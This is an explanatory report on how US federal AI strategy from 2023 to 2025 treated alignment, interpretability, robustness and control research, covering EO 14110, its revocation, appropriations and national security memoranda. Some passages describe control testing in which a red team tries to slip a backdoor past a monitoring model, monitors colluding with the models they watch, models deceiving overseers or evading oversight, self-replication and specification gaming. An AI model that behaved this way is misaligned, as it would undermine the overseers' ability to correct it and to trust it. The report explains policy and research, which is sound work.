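# Alignment Research in US Federal AI Strategy, 2023 to 2025

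## What alignment research is and how the federal government pays for research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Presidents Biden and Trump have both asked federal agencies for some of this research, despite having very different ideas about AI. Biden did so in October 2023 in Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), a broad order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In July 2025, his White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), which presents AI mainly as a contest with China but also calls for research into how models work, how people keep control of them, and how well they withstand attack.

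To judge what came of either text, a reader needs to know what researchers mean by a few terms and whether and how a president's instruction leads to funding for research.

### The research areas

After its first round of training, a language model only predicts text. It may well answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard example of alignment work. People rate the model's answers, and the ratings serve as a reward in further training, which shifts the model toward answers that people rate highly. The definition includes checking because a model can learn to give highly rated answers without learning to give correct ones.

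The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Whose intentions a model follows matters to government because an agency that buys a model is a user. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the possibility that a model that faithfully pursues its developer's aims could leave its users with less control over it.

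Interpretability research explains why a model behaves as it does, often by examining its internal workings. Suppose a model that screens loan applications rejects one. A researcher can record the signals inside the model as it reads the application, find one that seems to represent the applicant's ZIP code, suppress it, and run the model again. If the model now approves the application, the ZIP code was part of the reason for the rejection, regardless of the model's written explanation.

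Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The usual example of robustness work is adversarial training. Developers write inputs designed to make the model fail, such as a request for weapon instructions presented as a scene from a novel, and then train the model to recognize and handle them. Federal documents tend to define robustness only as resistance to attack. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, the House Science Committee described it as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China. This description leaves out failures in unfamiliar conditions, such as a model misreading a road sign in fog.

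### Two meanings of "control"

The term "control" causes the most confusion. Bengio and colleagues define it in its broad, ordinary sense, as the ability to influence a system's behavior in a desired way, including adjusting or halting it. The House Science Committee uses the word similarly, for ensuring that AI systems "remain in human control". Sandboxing is one example of control, in which engineers cut off a model's internet access or restrict which files it can change to contain the effects of its actions.

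Many safety researchers use the word more narrowly, for safeguards that prevent harm even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals nobody intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how they test such safeguards. With a coding assistant, for example, a "red team" of people plays the assistant's role and tries to slip a backdoor, a hidden way into the software, past the safeguards. A "blue team" tries to catch it, perhaps with a weaker model that reads the assistant's output and flags anything suspicious. If the red team keeps winning, the safeguards are not good enough. The safeguards can also fail if the monitoring model is itself misaligned and colludes with the model it monitors.

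Alignment and narrow control are therefore different research goals. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that an unaligned system might also be controlled, given sufficient safety measures. Whether any measures would be sufficient for a highly capable system is disputed. Anyone who doubts that alignment research will succeed in time has a strong reason to fund narrow control as insurance.

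Federal funding for "control" may or may not support control research in the narrow sense, which deals with models that try to get around their overseers. Making a drone reliably obey a recall order, for example, is control research only in the broad sense. The Action Plan's phrase, which DARPA (2026) quotes in its report on the research program AI Forge, is "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", and it does not include the word "alignment". The National Science Foundation's page on the same program, *AI Forge*, lists its aims as AI that behaves more dependably when the stakes are high, that its operators can understand, and that stays secure when an enemy tries to interfere. These aims allow for narrow control research but do not require it. It is safer to assume that "control" in a federal text has the broad sense unless the agency describes experiments in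 which the model itself acts as the adversary.

### The agencies

Five bodies do most of the directing and paying.

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates federal science policy and led the drafting of the Action Plan.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary technical guidance and houses a testing institute, founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and known from June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), until another renaming in autumn 2026.
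- The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives grants for research and education, largely to universities.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for ambitious military research, and its earlier projects contributed to the creation of the internet.
- The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, with three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and funds AI research of its own, some of it classified.

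### How an instruction becomes a grant

A research program ordered by the President goes through four stages: the President directs the work, the President requests money for it, Congress appropriates the money, and an agency awards it to researchers. A hypothetical program shows what can be lost along the way. Suppose a president signs an executive order in March telling NSF to start a program on interpretability, and NSF's staff estimate that it needs $10 million a year.

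An executive order can instruct agencies to start a program, but it provides no new money, because under the Constitution only Congress can provide funds. Graduate School USA's *How to Apply Core Federal Appropriations Rules* explains that agencies need both legal authority for an activity and an appropriation to cover it before they can commit public money. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* describes the statutes that enforce Congress's control over funding. One limits agencies to the purposes for which Congress provided the money, and another, the Antideficiency Act, forbids them to commit more than they have.

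Drafters therefore attach the phrase "subject to available appropriations" to instructions of this kind. An agency then has to act only as far as its existing funds allow. NSF's director could start the interpretability program at once by taking money from other research, or could hold a workshop, publish a summary and wait. Either would count as carrying out the order, so a program can end with the workshop summary.

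The federal budget calendar makes new money for NSF slow to arrive. The fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. The President's budget is due in Congress by the first Monday in February before the fiscal year begins. An order signed in March is too late for that year's budget. The next budget goes to Congress eleven months later and covers a fiscal year that starts eight months after that, so new money is at least nineteen months away. Because the cycles overlap, officials work on several at a time. In the timeline that NIST (2026) presented in June 2026, its staff had a spending plan for fiscal 2026, a request for fiscal 2027 before Congress and a request for fiscal 2028 in preparation.

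The request can shrink before Congress sees it. The Commerce Department first adjusts NIST's request to fit its own priorities, and then the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adjusts it to fit the President's. NSF has no parent department, so its request goes straight to OMB. Suppose OMB cuts the $10 million to $8 million.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the President's budget only makes recommendations, and Congress is free to ignore them. Congress can provide far more or far less than the President requests. For fiscal 2026, the President proposed cutting NSF's budget by 57 percent, but Congress rejected the cut and gave the agency $8.75 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

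Congress also often passes appropriations late. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act for the science agencies on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If agencies have no appropriation when the fiscal year starts in October, they either shut down much of their work or operate under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that broadly extends the previous year's funding and usually bars new programs. Congress funded all of fiscal 2025 with a continuing resolution. This is an inconvenience for an established program, but the hypothetical interpretability program is new and would probably get nothing under a year-long continuing resolution.

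Suppose that Congress passes a full appropriation. The act would not normally mention interpretability. It gives an agency large lump sums, such as the $7.2 billion NSF got for research in fiscal 2026, and the appropriations committees set out how they expect the agency to spend the money in a separate explanatory statement. In this case, the committees write that NSF should spend "up to $6 million" on interpretability.

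Such a sentence expresses what Congress expects, but it does not bind an agency unless the act itself makes it binding, according to *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Agencies ignore such statements "at the peril of strained relations with the Congress". *Principles* draws this rule from the leading case, which GAO decided in 1975. Congress had given the Navy a lump sum of slightly over $3 billion for research and development, and the accompanying conference report set aside $20 million of it for a fighter, on condition that the Navy adapt the model the Air Force had already selected. The Navy chose a different aircraft, and a manufacturer protested. GAO ruled that the contract was legal because the condition was in the report and not in the statute. An agency may usually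 even spend nothing on a program that shares a lump sum with others, provided that no law requires the program and the money goes to another authorized use.

Congress can make the explanatory statement's figures binding by incorporating them into the act by reference, and GAO has described a case where it did. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the figures are somewhere between binding and nonbinding. The act's text in the Congressional Record (2026) gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a conference committee's statement, which under the GAO rule would be only an expectation. But Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that agencies must also submit spending plans within 45 days and get the committees' approval before they cut a program listed in the statement.

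The wording around a dollar figure determines whether it is a ceiling or a floor. "Not to exceed", "not more than" and "up to" set a ceiling, so an agency can comply by spending nothing. "Not less than" and "no less than" set a floor, and the agency cannot move any unspent part of that amount to another purpose in the same appropriation. The fiscal 2026 statement uses both. It provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. A news story that reports $10 million for CAISI therefore presents the maximum as if it were the amount provided.

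An agency's total appropriation can also rise while funding for its own laboratories falls. NIST's appropriation rose about 60 percent, from $1,157 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847 million in fiscal 2026. In the breakdown that NIST gave its advisers, $663 million of the 2026 total was for outside projects that members of Congress had chosen. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $857 million to $844 million.

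The invented program now has a ceiling of $6 million but has not yet funded any researchers. The Antideficiency Act requires the budget office to first apportion the money, or release it to the agency in portions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reporting on Agency Budget Execution* (2022). The agency then draws up a spending plan, publishes a call for proposals, has experts review the submissions and signs the awards. Each step takes weeks or months, and a third of the fiscal year may already have passed. NSF's staff might plan for $5 million, keep $1 million of that for computing time and workshops, and sign grants worth $4 million. NSF can legally spend the $1 million between the plan and the ceiling on other research funded from the same lump sum.

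Funding can change even after Congress has provided it. According to *The Executive Budget Process*, another guide from the Congressional Research Service, agencies can transfer funds between accounts or reprogram them within one, with permission from Congress. The President can withhold funds temporarily or propose that Congress cancel them permanently. If an agency pays a three-year grant in yearly installments, the second and third payments depend on future appropriations.

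## What Executive Order 14110 asked for

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) set out the Biden White House's AI research priorities five months before Biden signed EO 14110. It deals with alignment more directly than the order does, but it came without a budget. The order set deadlines mostly for tests and guidance, not for the basic research that the plan had called for.

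### The 2023 research plan

The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and this was its third plan for AI research, after those of 2016 and 2019. The fourth of the plan's nine strategies, on safety and security, starts from the unsolved problem of how much testing is enough before deployment if a system's outputs vary or nobody can fully explain them. Most of the research the council wanted under this strategy was on robustness. It wanted testing methods that keep up with larger models, and defenses against attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. It also wanted work on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program stays within set bounds.

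The council devoted one paragraph to long-term risks. It named existential risk from artificial general intelligence, which might arise through self-modifying AI, and specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task its designers wanted. For example, a language model might earn high ratings for wrong answers. The council judged that these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research, but it did not outline a research program.

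The plan lists "appropriate metrics for goal alignment" among open problems in AI security. Such metrics would measure how far a model's goals depart from its developers' goals, but researchers would still need other methods to bring the two together.

In the plan, the council uses "interpretability" in an unusual sense, to mean that users can make sense of a system's behavior in context, which it thought would require research into communication. It calls the problem of explaining a deep learning model "explainability" and treats that as technical. Under this definition, a study of how best to word a loan rejection would count as interpretability research, but recording the signals inside the model that rejected the loan would not. The council does call elsewhere in the plan for theoretical work on how generative AI operates.

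These priorities had support outside government. The White House had asked for public comments in 2022 and received more than 60 responses, most of which raised ethics or safety and security.

The National Science and Technology Council says the plan exists to "coordinate and focus" federal research spending. The plan provided no money, but the council proposed ways to measure agencies' progress, such as total investment in AI research and the number of federally supported testbeds. None of these measures separates safety research from the rest. An agency that doubled its spending on crop-monitoring software would look better on the main measure, total investment, even if it cut its safety research slightly.

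### What the order commissioned

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, many of them on subjects such as immigration, jobs, civil rights and health care. The following clauses are the most relevant to research.

| Clause | Who had to act | Task | Due | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | NIST | Guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming, plus work on benchmarks | July 26, 2024 | Guidance |
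| 4.1(b) | Energy Department | A plan for model evaluation tools and testbeds | July 26, 2024 | Tests |
| 4.2(a) | Commerce Department | A rule that AI companies report on their models, including red-team results | January 28, 2024 | Information |
| 5.2(a)(i) | NSF | A pilot of the National AI Research Resource | January 28, 2024 | Computing power and data |
| 5.2(a)(ii) | NSF | At least one regional innovation program focused on AI | March 28, 2024 | Regional development |
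| 5.2(a)(iii) | NSF | At least four new AI research institutes | April 22, 2025 | Research |
| 9(c)(i) | NSF, with the Energy Department | A research network on privacy | February 27, 2024 | Research coordination |

The order gave robustness more attention than the other research areas, mainly through provisions on testing. It defines red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, including "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". NIST had to write guidelines to help developers run such tests. It also had to adapt two of its existing frameworks, on managing AI risk and writing secure software, to generative AI. Its work on benchmarks was to focus on harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

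The Energy Department's tools had to cover nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, and to account for what AI systems would soon be able to do. The department also had to develop guardrails to reduce the risks. This is one of the few places in the order where Biden asked an agency to make models safer, not only to test them or write guidance.

Most of the tests the order names concern misuse by people. For example, testing whether a chatbot can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen shows what the model could do for a malicious user, but not whether it has goals that nobody intended. A model that faithfully did whatever its user wanted would be especially dangerous in that user's hands. The same test can contribute to alignment research if the developer trained the model to refuse and the evaluator checks whether it does.

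Control in the narrow sense, of safeguards against a misaligned model, comes closest to appearing in a definition. A "dual-use foundation model" is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such threats:

- making it much easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
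- enabling powerful cyberattacks;
- permitting the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The third example could describe a person who uses AI to get around oversight, but it also fits a model that deceives its overseers. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against the dangerous uses.

However, Biden assigned follow-up work mainly on the first two examples. The Department of Homeland Security had to evaluate how AI could help people make weapons, and the benchmarks and the Energy Department's tools explicitly covered weapons or cyber risks. No agency had to develop a test for deception by a model or study how to prevent it. NIST could have included deception in its red-teaming guidelines, but the order did not require it to.

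The order refers to interpretability only indirectly. Its opening principles call for addressing security risks "while navigating AI's opacity and complexity". A later section encourages independent regulators to consider clarifying what they expect of companies' "ability to explain their use of AI models". Neither passage calls for research into how models work.

Another clause could have helped interpretability researchers, who often need access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs). Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public on models whose weights are widely available. The consultation had to cover the benefits of such models for safety research and the risk that users would remove their safeguards. The department then had to send the President a report with policy recommendations, so this clause was also a request for advice.

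### What NSF had to do

Of the order's tasks, NSF's came closest to a research program. They included a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data, models and training for researchers. The 2023 plan had explained that academics needed such a resource because many AI researchers were leaving universities for companies with better resources. A university team cannot study the inside of a large model without enough computing power to run it, so the pilot could have helped alignment research considerably. But the order opened it to AI research in general, without setting aside a share for safety.

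The new institutes would join 25 that NSF already funded. Biden wanted NSF's work under this section to advance "risk-mitigation methods" and trustworthy AI, alongside innovation and commercialization. He did not specify a topic for any institute, so four institutes on uses of AI in science or farming could have met the requirement. The new institutes were due 540 days after the order, in April 2025, three months after Trump revoked it.

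Privacy was the only field in which Biden explicitly told NSF to fund a research effort. NSF had 120 days to fund a network of researchers working on privacy techniques, such as ways to analyze personal data without exposing anyone's records. It also had to prioritize research that would encourage agencies to adopt these techniques. This shows that an executive order can single out a technical field for support, but this one has no equivalent clause for interpretability or alignment.

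The order made all of this "subject to the availability of appropriations". The clause on the Energy Department's testbeds repeats this condition for carrying out the plan, but not for writing it. The order's only dollar figure is up to $2 million in prize money for programs that help small businesses with AI.

There was a reasonable case for starting with tests. Agencies could write guidelines and run evaluations within a year using existing staff, whereas a new grant program would probably have needed new money and taken much longer. The government also had little independent knowledge of what the leading models could do. But the council had asked only months earlier how much testing is enough, and nobody had answered, so NIST had to write guidance on testing before researchers had settled how much a successful test proves. Developers could also use a test to detect that a model deceives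 its users and still not know how to stop it.

### The reporting thresholds

The order's strongest demand on companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or intending to, had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights and how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests.

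The schedule left a gap. Commerce had 90 days to impose the reporting requirement, but NIST had 270 days to write the guidance on red-teaming. For up to six months, companies would report on tests of their own design. During this period they had to include any results on four subjects:

- help with biological weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
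- the possibility of self-replication.

Self-replication is the subject most relevant to control, because people may be unable to shut down a model that can copy itself to other computers. But the clause covered only tests that "the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report.

Commerce was supposed to define which models and computing clusters the requirement covered. In the meantime, the order set thresholds based on computing power. A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing one threshold by the other gives the time that such a cluster would need to train such a model:

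10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

This training time is a minimum, because no real cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long. At 40 percent of the maximum, the same training would take 29 days. The cluster would need 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023.

The two thresholds could also apply separately. A cluster at one-tenth of the speed threshold could run at full capacity for 116 days and train a model that reached the compute threshold. The developer would then have to report the model, but the owner would not have to report the cluster.

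The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. The cluster in the example would reach it in less than 17 minutes. Biden evidently thought a fairly small model could be dangerous if it specialized in biology.

Computing power is a practical threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas it can discover a model's capabilities only by testing the finished model. But computing power does not directly measure whether a model deceives people or escapes their control, which is part of the order's definition of a dangerous model. The interim rule would have covered a large but harmless model and not a smaller one that was good at deception. The reports were for the government, and the clause did not require officials to share them with outside researchers.

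### What agencies delivered by January 2025

Agencies had finished several of these tasks by the following autumn. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024, mentions guidelines issued under section 4.1(a) and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. It also cites OMB's guidance on agencies' own use of AI, dated March 28, 2024, the order's deadline.

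The Department of Energy contributed computing power to the pilot. It said it planned to keep Summit, once the world's fastest supercomputer, running through October 2024 so that researchers could use it under the order. It also offered researchers the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois for training and running models and for data-intensive work.

In the order, a "testbed" is a facility for rigorously testing a technology, including how well it performs. The term includes facilities for trying out new computer hardware. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes machines such as Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which lets researchers measure how well new Nvidia chips run programs that combine AI with conventional scientific computing. Argonne's testbed was likewise meant to advance the use of AI in science. Researchers could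 run safety evaluations on such machines, but the existence of a testbed is not evidence that they did.

There is better evidence of safety testing at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. By May 2024 it was already evaluating and red-teaming models under the order, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). Section 4.1(b) describes this work, which started before the July deadline. The work also fits the order's emphasis on misuse, since the agency specializes in nuclear weapons, not in whether models pursue unintended goals.

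The amount of money that supported the testbeds and evaluations is hard to establish. The order provided none and told the department to use "existing solutions where possible", so the costs probably came out of budgets that also paid for supercomputers and scientific research. The department wanted more money, and the initiative that Axios reported on would have included "trustworthy and secure AI" as one focus, alongside faster computers and scientific discovery. A related Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, proposed a dedicated AI program at the department and cited section 4.1(b) in its findings. Congress would still have had to pass the bill and appropriate the money.

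The Department of Energy continued building testbeds under Trump. In May 2026, its cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, where utilities and technology providers can check the security and reliability of AI models used in energy systems, according to CDO Magazine's *DOE Launches 'Mjölnir' AI Testbed to Secure Energy Infrastructure* (2026). Biden's order had requested this kind of robustness work for critical infrastructure. News of the launch also mentioned $293 million, which the department had announced for 26 science and technology challenges under a wider program, the Genesis Mission, and not for the testbed.

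### The 2024 memorandum

EO 14110 mostly left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate national security memorandum. Section 4.8 gave White House officials 270 days to submit a draft, and Biden signed the memorandum about three months after that deadline. It runs to nearly 40 pages, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and has a classified annex. The public text goes further than the order on alignment research.

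The memorandum defines AI safety as the ways people and organizations reduce harm from AI, including harm from malicious use, accidents and "unintended behavior" of models. This last category covers misalignment, though the definition lists it as one of several causes of harm.

In section 3.3(h) of the memorandum, Biden told eight agencies to "prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness". They were the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NSF, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Possible subjects include interpretability and formal methods, along with privacy, civil liberties, how people interact with AI, and the labeling of AI-generated content. A separate instruction to the same agencies covers research on the "security, robustness, and reliability of AI systems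 and controls".

The President had now asked for interpretability research by name, which he had not done in EO 14110. But agencies had to prioritize safety research only "as appropriate", and the work "may include" interpretability, so an agency could comply by funding other subjects on the list or by continuing research it already supported. The Biden administration attached no dollar amount or deadline to either instruction. "Controls" probably has the broad sense here, since the sentence is about security and reliability.

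Biden's memorandum was more exact about testing, giving NIST's testing institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. They were closer to the concerns of control researchers than the Energy Department's list in EO 14110 had been. The institute still depended on companies to cooperate, as the memorandum acknowledges.

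The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks. It had 120 days to try to develop a way of testing models quickly, and 180 days to complete its first evaluations, which had to follow within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, it was also to test modified models, including ones with additional training that might improve their performance. A model that fails a dangerous task in its standard form may succeed after someone retrains it. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of models' ability to assist cyberattacks.

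The memorandum also required annual reports, for at least five years, on how agencies had carried out its instructions. This requirement covered the departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, the intelligence agencies and two foreign-affairs bodies. It did not cover NSF or the Department of Homeland Security, although both were among the eight agencies told to prioritize safety research. It therefore did not require NSF to tell the President whether it had funded any work on interpretability.

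Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. The earliest fixed deadline in its section on safety, for the nuclear and cyber tests, was February 21, 2025, a month after he left.

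## What the January 2025 revocation ended and what survived

Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. Most of the work relevant to alignment research continued because it did not depend on the order alone. The main loss was the requirement that AI companies report to the government.

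### The two orders

Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025) is mostly a list of the Biden orders and memoranda that Trump revoked, 78 by the count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. EO 14110 appears between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons for the revocations concerned diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, and did not mention AI.

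When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he told two White House officials to review what agencies had done under all the orders he revoked that day, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. He gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. He gave agencies no new instructions on AI that day.

Executive Order 14179, signed on January 23, deals only with AI and makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this. They also had to review every action taken under EO 14110 and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or might obstruct it. The agency responsible for each of those actions then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" it, or propose to, as far as the law allowed.

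Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the January 2025 order as terminating all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. The text is narrower, because reviewers first had to find that a measure conflicted with the goal of American AI dominance, and agencies could leave everything else alone. But Trump did not say how to decide what counted as a conflict. Guidance on red-teaming, for example, might hinder dominance by delaying a model's release, or help it by persuading foreign buyers to trust American models.

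### Why revocation does not undo everything

Once the President revokes an executive order, agencies no longer have to start or finish its tasks, but what they have already done remains. A guideline NIST has published stays published until NIST withdraws it. Money Congress has appropriated remains available for the purpose Congress chose, because a president cannot repeal an appropriations act. Trump's two orders also state that they do not impair any authority agencies have by law.

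The same principle applies to older orders that EO 14110 had changed. One of these, issued in 2015, declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In March 2025, Trump notified Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) that the emergency remained in effect.

An organization can also outlast the order if it has another legal basis. The Commerce Department used its own authority to set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST, and EO 14110 does not mention the institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* pointed out at the time that Trump's new order did not address the institute's future. The institute lost staff and got a new name in June 2025, but it still tests companies' models before release under voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine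 (2026).

Programs required by statute are the hardest for a president to end. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires the President to sustain support for AI research, including through grants and testbeds, until January 2031. NIST must maintain a risk management framework for trustworthy AI, and NSF must run a program to fund a network of AI research institutes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide effect that were still current in July 2025. They came from laws, OMB guidance and executive orders, including two orders from Trump's first term.

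These laws protect programs more than research topics. NSF has to support AI institutes, for example, but it could comply without funding one on interpretability.

### The status of the main directives

The table covers the order's main directives related to research, along with two instructions from the 2024 memorandum that followed from it.

| Directive | Position on January 20, 2025 | What happened next | Status |
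|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports on models and computing clusters, 4.2(a) | Commerce had run a first survey and proposed a rule | Commerce did not make the rule final | Lapsed |
| NIST guidelines on safe development and red-teaming, 4.1(a) | NIST had issued guidelines | They stayed published | Completed |
| Energy Department evaluation tools and testbeds, 4.1(b) | Testbeds and some model evaluations were running | The department kept building testbeds | Continued |
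| Pilot of the National AI Research Resource, 5.2(a)(i) | The pilot was running | NSF kept it going | Continued |
| At least four new AI research institutes, 5.2(a)(iii) | The deadline was three months away | The deadline disappeared, but the 2020 act still required a program of institutes | Deadline lapsed, program continued |
| OMB guidance on agencies' own use of AI, 10.1 | OMB had issued two memoranda | OMB replaced both in April 2025 | Rewritten |
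| National security memorandum, 4.8 | Biden had signed it in October 2024 | Trump replaced it in June 2026 | Rewritten |
| Voluntary testing by the NIST institute, memorandum 3.3(c) | Testing had begun | The institute kept testing under its new name | Continued |
| Safety research at eight agencies, memorandum 3.3(h) | The instruction had no deadline or budget | It stood until June 2026, when Trump issued a different list of subjects | Rewritten |

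*Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, divides the order into 150 requirements. The Biden White House claimed to have completed 69 that were due within 180 days, but Stanford's researchers could confirm only 49 from public information. Agencies may have finished the other 20 without publishing the results.

The Council on Foreign Relations judged that agencies had essentially completed the order's tasks before Biden left office, and that the repeal therefore had "little substantive impact". This is fair for one-time tasks such as writing guidelines, but not for the reporting requirement, which was supposed to produce new information every quarter.

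### The reporting requirement

Major AI developers and computing providers had already answered a mandatory Commerce Department survey before the department proposed a permanent rule, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed making the reports quarterly.

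The proposed rule kept the order's computing thresholds but would have excluded some slower clusters by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have reported their plans for the following six months, as Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains.

The AI reporting rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order that had called for it. Commerce could drop it easily because a proposal does not bind anyone. A final rule would have been harder to abandon. In May 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of Biden-era export controls it had already issued. The controls remained legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the announcement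 was itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit it to Congress.

The revocation ended officials' legal right to learn which large models companies were planning and what their red teams had found. It had little direct effect on outside researchers, since the government did not have to share the companies' reports with them. The Defense Production Act, on which the reporting requirement relied, did not change, but companies do not have to report under it unless a president decides to require it.

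Trump partly returned to the issue on June 2, 2026, with an order that created a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing their most advanced models. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Trump asked some companies to give officials 30 days to review a model but did not require licenses or advance approval. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the administration had briefly considered licensing.

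A developer can therefore refuse to take part, which it could not have done under Biden's rule. But if it does take part, officials may learn more than they would have under that rule, which relied on the company's own tests. By testing a model themselves, they could find a tendency to deceive that the company never looked for.

### The 2024 memorandum

Biden's national security memorandum survived both January orders. The national security adviser's recommendations on it were due by March 6, 2025, but Trump left it in place until June 5, 2026. That was more than 16 months after he revoked the order that had commissioned it. Until then, eight agencies were still formally instructed to prioritize safety research, with interpretability among the suggested subjects. The instruction probably carried little weight, since it had no budget and the new administration had put the whole memorandum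 under review.

The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to prioritize research on "reliability, robustness, steerability, and controllability". It defines steerability as being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives. This is close to a definition of alignment, closer than anything in EO 14110's research instructions. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, which is control in the broad sense. Robustness includes performance outside intended conditions, so it covers more than resistance to attack.

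The new list omits interpretability, which researchers might need to shape a model's internal behavior. Trump also tied the research to "mission requirements" and, unlike Biden, did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Department or NSF. The new version is therefore a better guide to research priorities for defense and intelligence agencies than for universities.

In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said that Biden's memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors. Nguyen and Horowitz were more measured in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, found more continuity than change in policy, but doubted that the administration would follow its own language on accountability. Nguyen, formerly the National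 Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, saw a larger change in testing. Biden had assigned testing largely to NIST, and national security agencies would now do it themselves.

### Did the revocation end safety research?

Judging by the table, federal safety research survived the revocation. The order had commissioned little of it, and the testbeds, the computing pilot and the institute's testing all continued. NSF terminated research grants in 2025 and the NIST institute lost staff, but the revocation of EO 14110 did not legally require either.

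The revocation also had practical effects. It ended the reporting requirement, the order's one strong demand on companies. Agencies could still do most of what Biden had asked, but fewer of them had to, and they now had to ensure that the work did not conflict with a policy of AI dominance. For example, an Energy Department laboratory already testing models for nuclear risks could continue. A manager who wanted to start a project on deceptive models could no longer cite EO 14110's concern with models that evade human oversight, and would need a different justification.

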